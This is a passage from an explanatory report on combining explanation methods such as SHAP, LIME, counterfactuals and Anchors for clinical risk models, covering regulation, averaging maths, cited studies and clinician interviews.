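European and American rules call for information that people can use, but none prescribes SHAP, LIME or any other method, and none requires a developer to use more than one. In the EU, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that are essentially automated, so a score that a doctor weighs with other evidence may fall outside it. Mesinovic and colleagues note that data protection authorities have to decide what counts as "meaningful" information under that article. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice held that providing a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, which comes close to requiring a counterfactual. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret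 the output and use it appropriately, but for AI in medical devices these duties begin no earlier than August 2027. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, also issues guidance that is not legally binding. Elangovan and Ting report that this guidance calls for explainability in proportion to clinical risk but offers no way to resolve disagreement between attribution methods.

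## Ways of combining methods and what each achieves

A hospital that wants more than one explanation method still has to decide what to do with the explanations. The advice from Mesinovic and colleagues to combine diverse methods could refer to any of four practices:

| Practice | What it involves | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Choosing a method for each question | A correct answer to each question |
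| Cross-checking | Comparing explanations of the same prediction | A warning when an explanation is faulty |
| Averaging | Merging several explanations into one | Less error than a single method |
| Layering | Showing one explanation, with others a click away | More detail when a clinician needs it |

Evidence for one practice is not evidence for the others. Averaging even works against matching, because it merges answers that matching keeps apart.

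### Matching methods to questions

Matching has the best support in theory, since the choice of a good explanation depends on what the user wants to know. For the ward patient with all three abnormal inputs, it could look like this:

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the risk 70% and not a healthy patient's 5%? | SHAP, healthy reference | Oxygen 20 points, breathing 20, long stay 25 |
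| What single change would stop the alert? | Counterfactuals | Normal oxygen or normal breathing |
| Which readings guarantee an alert? | Anchors | Low oxygen with fast breathing |
| Does the model miss more deteriorations in one ethnic group? | None | Needs patient outcomes |

A team that starts from its questions will also notice when no explanation method can answer one of them.

The main objection is that clinicians may mistake which question an explanation answers. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, six of 15 heart specialists and nurses misread a table of three separate counterfactuals as one patient's readings over time. A cardiologist worried that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to order a blood transfusion, mistaking a fact about the model for medical advice. Printing the question above each explanation would help prevent the first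 mistake, but would probably help less with the second.

Developers can also choose the wrong questions. One of the cardiologists said that a risk of 83% meant little alone, but that a tenfold rise would be reason to call the patient at once. None of the three explanations covered changes over time. SHAP could have done so with the patient's earlier readings as the reference, so this cardiologist needed that change to SHAP more than another method.

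### Cross-checking one method against another

*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends supplementing SHAP with methods such as LIME and permutation importance to confirm that the results are robust. It is often unclear what to do when the methods disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but ranked them differently. LIME's top input, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. The study's system gives a language model only the top four inputs to write about, so the text would include home ownership only if it were based on LIME's ranking. Comparing the two methods reveals this discrepancy but does not show which ranking is better.

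A disagreement is more useful if someone has worked out beforehand what it would mean. SHAP gives the ward patient's low oxygen 20 points, but making the oxygen normal lowers the prediction by 35. With a healthy patient as the reference, these two figures would be equal in any model without interactions. The extra 15 points are half of the interaction between low oxygen and fast breathing. A developer could run this comparison for every input and flag the predictions for which SHAP values are a poor guide to single changes. It takes only one extra run of the model per input. (Equal figures are less informative, because two interactions can cancel out.)

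The main objection to cross-checking is that explanations can agree and still be wrong. Related methods such as SHAP and LIME can share an error, so two matching charts may increase a doctor's confidence more than a single chart would without justifying it.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Developers can also change the model to make its explanations agree. The researchers behind *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* trained neural networks to minimise, in effect,

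(1 − λ) × prediction error − λ × agreement

where agreement combines two correlations between the plain gradient and integrated gradients, one for their values and one for their rankings. When λ is 0 this is ordinary training, and higher values sacrifice some accuracy for more agreement.

The training increased agreement between explanation methods, as intended. On Californian housing data, the proportion of pairs of inputs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of a case) also rose, from 56% to 79%, although the training used neither. On a dataset about electricity, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

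The researchers also checked whether training for agreement had made the explanations meaningless. They added random inputs to the electricity data and counted how often LIME ranked at least one of them in its top five. This happened in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. A random ranking would include one in more than 98% of cases.

A model can, however, become easier to explain by losing something it needs to predict accurately. SHAP and a narrow LIME fit agree perfectly about the ward model's twin, which has no interaction. But the twin predicts a 50% risk for a patient with low oxygen and a long stay, whereas the ward model predicts 35%. If the ward model is right, replacing it with the twin would make the explanations agree but cause false alarms. If such patients were rare, average accuracy would fall only slightly, and the problem could be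 missed.

The networks in the experiment became more nearly linear as λ rose. That can't fully explain the agreement, because penalising large weights also made networks more linear but hardly changed agreement.

If a developer trains a model so that different explanation methods agree, their agreement shows that the choice of method matters less for that model. It is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, and it is not evidence that the predictions are right. A hospital considering such a model should compare its errors with those of a version trained in the usual way, especially for patients with dangerous combinations of readings. None of the three datasets in the study was clinical, and the researchers did not test whether people made better judgements with the new models.

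### Why averaging can reduce error

Averaging has the clearest mathematical argument in its favour. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, start by assuming that a "true" explanation exists. Let t be the true share of one input, eⱼ the share that method j gives it, and ē the average over all the methods. The squared error of method j is

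(eⱼ − t)² = (eⱼ − ē)² + 2(eⱼ − ē)(ē − t) + (ē − t)²

Averaging both sides over the methods removes the middle term, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(ē − t)² = average of (eⱼ − t)² − average of (eⱼ − ē)²

In words, the squared error of the average equals the methods' mean squared error minus their spread. If the true share is 20 points, two sets of three methods could give these results:

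| Outputs | Average | Mean squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 22, 30 | 22 | 46.7 | 42.7 | 4 |
| 30, 31, 32 | 31 | 121.7 | 0.7 | 121 |

Averaging works well in the first row because the errors point in different directions. In the second row the methods share an error of about 11 points, which averaging doesn't remove. A user who didn't know the true share would probably trust the second set more, because its outputs agree.

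The spread can't be negative, so the average does at least as well as picking a method at random would in the long run. But the average doesn't always beat the best method. In the first row, the method that gives 22 does as well as the average, and in the second row, the method that gives 30 does better.

Rieger and Hansen tested averaging the explanations from several methods on five image-recognition networks. They removed the parts of each image that an explanation ranked highest and scored how quickly the network's output fell. For one network, the average of five methods scored 81.1, compared with 77.8 for the best single method. The average led by 0.5 to 1.7 points on three other networks and tied on the fifth. Giving less weight to parts of the image where the methods disagreed worked about as well or slightly better. Rieger and Hansen also report that averages are harder to manipulate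 by tampering with the input, which someone might do to hide a model's bias.

### When there is no single true explanation

The identity is correct for any value of t, but it is useful only if all the methods are trying to estimate the same t. SHAP and a narrow LIME fit are not:

| | Low oxygen | Fast breathing | Long stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, healthy reference | 20 | 20 | 25 | 65 |
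| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | 35 | 35 | 25 | 95 |
| Average | 27.5 | 27.5 | 25 | 80 |

The SHAP values divide up the 65 points between this patient and a healthy one, and the LIME coefficients give the effect of each single change. The average does neither. Its total is 15 points too high for the first purpose, and making the oxygen normal would lower the risk by 35 points, not 27.5. (LIME would give exactly these averages in a wider neighbourhood, where each difference from the patient cut the weight to a third. But nobody had a reason to ask about that neighbourhood.)

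Rieger and Hansen rescale each explanation so that its values add up to one, because different methods use different units, but this doesn't solve the problem. Averaging the rescaled explanations gives 34% to low oxygen, 34% to fast breathing and 32% to the long stay. A doctor would conclude that the three inputs matter about equally, although neither method gave that result.

Averaging can also cancel out a relevant input. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* that if three methods give an input the values v, v and −2v, the average is zero, even though the input is relevant according to every method. They average rankings instead and penalise inputs whose sign differs between methods.

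The choice between these two ways of averaging greatly affected their results. They labelled an explanation robust if it stayed similar when the inputs changed slightly, both for the case being explained and for its neighbours. At the same threshold, 62% of explanations in a cancer dataset were robust with averaged rankings and 100% with averaged values. On bank marketing data, 65% were robust with averaged rankings and 45% with averaged values.

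An average can also be harder to read than the explanations it combines. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) give the example of two explanations, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), that each give credit to only one input. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), splits the credit equally between the two inputs. The paper proposes ways to look for a simpler compromise, but a simple explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model.

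### Choosing the weights

Instead of giving every method the same weight, one can search for the weights that do best on a test. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, do this separately for each prediction. If φʲ is the explanation from method j, the combined explanation is φ = Σ ωⱼφʲ, where the weights ωⱼ are never negative and add up to one. To make it more faithful, they choose the weights that minimise its infidelity:

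average over I of [ Σ Iᵢφᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Here, I is a random change to the inputs. The first term is the change in the prediction that the explanation implies, and the second is the change that actually occurs. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve quickly. Decker and colleagues can also tune the weights for robustness, so that the explanation changes less when the input changes slightly.

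They tested this on 500 images for each of several networks. These are the results for a network called ResNet18, and lower is better in both columns:

| | Infidelity | Average sensitivity to small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 2.916 | 0.483 |
| Equal weights | 2.928 | 0.529 |
| Weights tuned for faithfulness | **2.595** | 0.471 |
| Weights tuned for robustness | 2.956 | **0.410** |

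Equal weights did slightly worse than the best single method in both columns, and their infidelity was worse for all five networks in that comparison. Tuned weights did better than any single method on the property they were tuned for. The weights tuned for robustness did not improve infidelity on this network, so a user still has to decide which property to tune for.

For faithfulness, that decision includes choosing the perturbation I, and Sarpong and Commey note that each way of perturbing the inputs produces a different infidelity measure. Suppose we tune the weights for SHAP and the narrow LIME fit on the ward patient. If we make one input normal at a time, LIME predicts every change exactly and gets all the weight. If we make all three normal at once, SHAP is exact and gets all the weight. The optimisation then chooses the method that suits the question, as matching does. Using a mixture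 of the two kinds of change would mix the two explanations, and the user might not know what question the result answers.

Other definitions of faithfulness create the same difficulty. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares infidelity with two tests that keep or remove the most important inputs, and reports that such measures can rank the same pair of explanations differently. Decker and colleagues partly address this concern. They tuned the weights using a test that blurs random pixels, and the tuned explanations still did best when the test replaced pixels with zeros or the image's average. This is reassuring about small changes to the test, but it doesn't help a doctor choose between what SHAP measures and what LIME measures.

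The best weights also varied between images, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. On a ward, two patients could get charts that look the same but come mostly from different methods. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that tuning takes more computing time and that a weakness shared by all the methods could carry over to the combination. They recommend combining diverse methods, which should help with shared errors but makes it less likely that they all measure the same thing.

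### Averaging over models or patients

Averaging attributions makes more sense when one method explains many models, because the attributions all measure the same thing. If one accurate model relies on systolic pressure and another on mean pressure, the average gives some credit to each. That is useful to a researcher studying the disease, but it would mislead a nurse whose model ignores mean pressure.

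Caraker and colleagues analyse a procedure of this kind, called DASH, which gives every independently trained model equal weight. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) applied it to LIME explanations of 30 boosted-tree models of breast cancer. The top inputs described the concavity, texture, area and perimeter of cells, and came from much the same families of measurements as TreeSHAP's top inputs. The procedure can therefore work with more than one explanation method, but the similar rankings do not establish that either ranking is right.

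A related proposal, *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), averages explanations from three different types of model. If one model predicts the opposite outcome, the researchers reverse the signs of its explanation so that all three refer to the same outcome and can be compared. However, a doctor who saw only the average would not learn that one model disagreed about the patient.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, suggest reporting only the comparisons that hold in all the accurate models. In their example, two inputs were equally important by design, but their average importance across five neural networks was 4.65 for one and 3.90 for the other. One network, which had the second-lowest error, ranked them in the opposite order. Laberge and colleagues therefore leave these two inputs unranked relative to each other and still report that both matter more than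 the other two. This is more cautious than an average and gives the reader less to misinterpret, but it leaves the ranking incomplete.

Bhatt and colleagues explain a prediction by averaging the Shapley values of the most similar patients in the training data, giving closer patients more weight. On intensive care records used to predict sepsis, this reduced the average sensitivity of the explanations from 0.47 to 0.31, but it also spread the attribution over more inputs. However, the average describes the neighbours' predictions. If this patient's oxygen has just fallen and the neighbours' has not, the average will understate the most important change.

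### Layering explanations on a clinician's screen

Layering keeps the explanations separate and lets clinicians decide how many to read. The main evidence comes from *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, in which Haas, Högemann and Thomas interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. The researchers showed participants a prototype that estimates the risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, from seven blood measurements. Each participant saw SHAP, counterfactual and Anchors explanations of the same prediction for one patient, with a short introduction to each.

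| | Ranked first by | Average rank | Spoke positively about its effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 12 of 15 | 1.26 | 11 |
| Counterfactuals | 1 of 15 | 2.20 | 12 |
| Anchors | 2 of 15 | 2.53 | 7 |

Participants liked SHAP's bar chart because it was quick to read, though seven were unsure at first what the values meant. They found counterfactuals useful for thinking through a case but slow to read. Ten thought the Anchors rule, which used only two blood measurements, was too simple or gave them no new information. Others valued its brevity and could imagine it in a discharge letter. The counterfactuals did about as well as SHAP on trust even though only one person ranked them first, so the most popular format was not clearly the most trusted.

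Eight participants wanted a combination, either all three methods or at least SHAP with counterfactuals. Haas and colleagues recommend showing SHAP by default, with the other methods one click away. This design is reasonable, but they did not build or test it. The participants judged a single prediction from a model that the researchers themselves consider unfit for clinical use.

Layering can also leave wrong predictions unchecked, a weakness that interviews are unlikely to reveal. The clinicians said they would open the counterfactuals when a prediction seemed doubtful, so they would scrutinize a correct but surprising prediction but not a wrong one with a plausible SHAP chart. Opening the counterfactuals for a random sample of predictions, or whenever the model's uncertainty is high, would avoid depending on the clinician's first impression.

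No published trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to see one explanation method or several and compared the accuracy of their decisions. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compared attributions, counterfactuals and rules for a model of clinical deterioration. Clinicians understood all three, and all three increased their trust in the model, but these results don't show what a second type adds to the first. The blood-product experiment came closer to such a trial, but it measured acceptance of the advice, not whether the advice was right.

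Combining methods will probably have mixed results. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a review of ten studies in which explanations raised clinicians' trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust depending on their complexity and coherence. Adding a second method makes the display more complex, and less coherent if the explanations seem to conflict.

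### Tests that a combination should pass

Mesinovic and Zhu propose three tiers of evaluation that would apply to a combined display as well as to a single method:

| Tier | What researchers assess | A test of layered explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Agreement with medical knowledge, and review by experts | Cardiologists judge whether the explanations make sense |
| Decision impact | Accuracy, time and confidence | Clinicians decide on the same cases with one layer or several |
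| Workflow integration | Use in practice, and patient outcomes | Wards use the display for months and record what happens |

The interviews by Haas and colleagues belong to the minimum tier, which many studies don't reach. Of the 62 studies in the review *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, only 18 explicitly reported clinical validation through physician feedback.

The tiers are sensibly ordered by cost, but the minimum tier mostly measures plausibility, so an explanation of the pneumonia model that left out asthma would score well. Developers should therefore test faithfulness before asking experts for their opinion, for example by changing an input and seeing whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies.

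*A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* describes the CLIX-M checklist as a set of 14 items on clinical, machine-learning and decision attributes. The paper also reports that the checklist's developers, who include Brankovic, consider it a first step that needs prospective validation in clinical settings before it becomes a reporting standard.

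A checklist can expose a study's gaps, but researchers can still claim more than their answers support. In *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood sugar prediction, clinicians compared the model's decision paths with standard protocols, and the researchers searched the literature for support for thresholds such as a temperature of 36°C. The paper reasonably concludes that the patterns meet the CLIX-M requirement for plausibility. It also concludes that they reflect mechanisms and not coincidence, which doesn't follow, because a coincidental pattern can also match a protocol.

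### What several explanations cost

The most obvious drawback of showing a second explanation is the time it takes to read. Seven of the 15 participants in the German interviews complained about how dense the counterfactual table was or how long it took to read. If a ward gets 40 alerts a day and a second explanation takes 30 seconds, staff spend an extra 20 minutes a day reading. If five in six alerts are false alarms, as with eCARTv5 at the threshold described earlier, they spend almost 17 of those minutes on patients who are not about to deteriorate. Layering saves time only if staff leave most of the extra explanations closed, and then those explanations can't do much good.

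A less obvious drawback of using several methods is that developers can pick the most convenient explanation. Suppose each method has a 50% chance of ranking a medically plausible input first, whether or not the model is sound. A developer who tries four independent methods then has a 94% chance of finding at least one explanation that looks right. That chance would be lower if the methods were related, but higher if the developer also varied the reference group or the kernel width.

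A developer can report results selectively without publishing anything false. In the earlier example of two city districts, marginal removal gives ethnicity a share of zero and conditional removal gives it 2 points. Both figures are correct, but a company that wanted to reassure a hospital could show only the zero. Weighted averages allow even more choice. Popoola and Sheppard, for instance, combine SHAP and LIME with weights that users can set themselves or optimise to reflect each method's reliability.

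Clinicians, like developers, can choose the explanation that suits them when a screen offers several layers. A doctor who has already decided to discharge a patient can click until an explanation seems to support the decision. Developers can limit their own choice by writing down the question, method, reference group and settings before they see any explanations, and by reporting every method they tried. The software could record which layers clinicians opened and whether they had already made a decision, so that a hospital could at least find out how often they look for support afterward.
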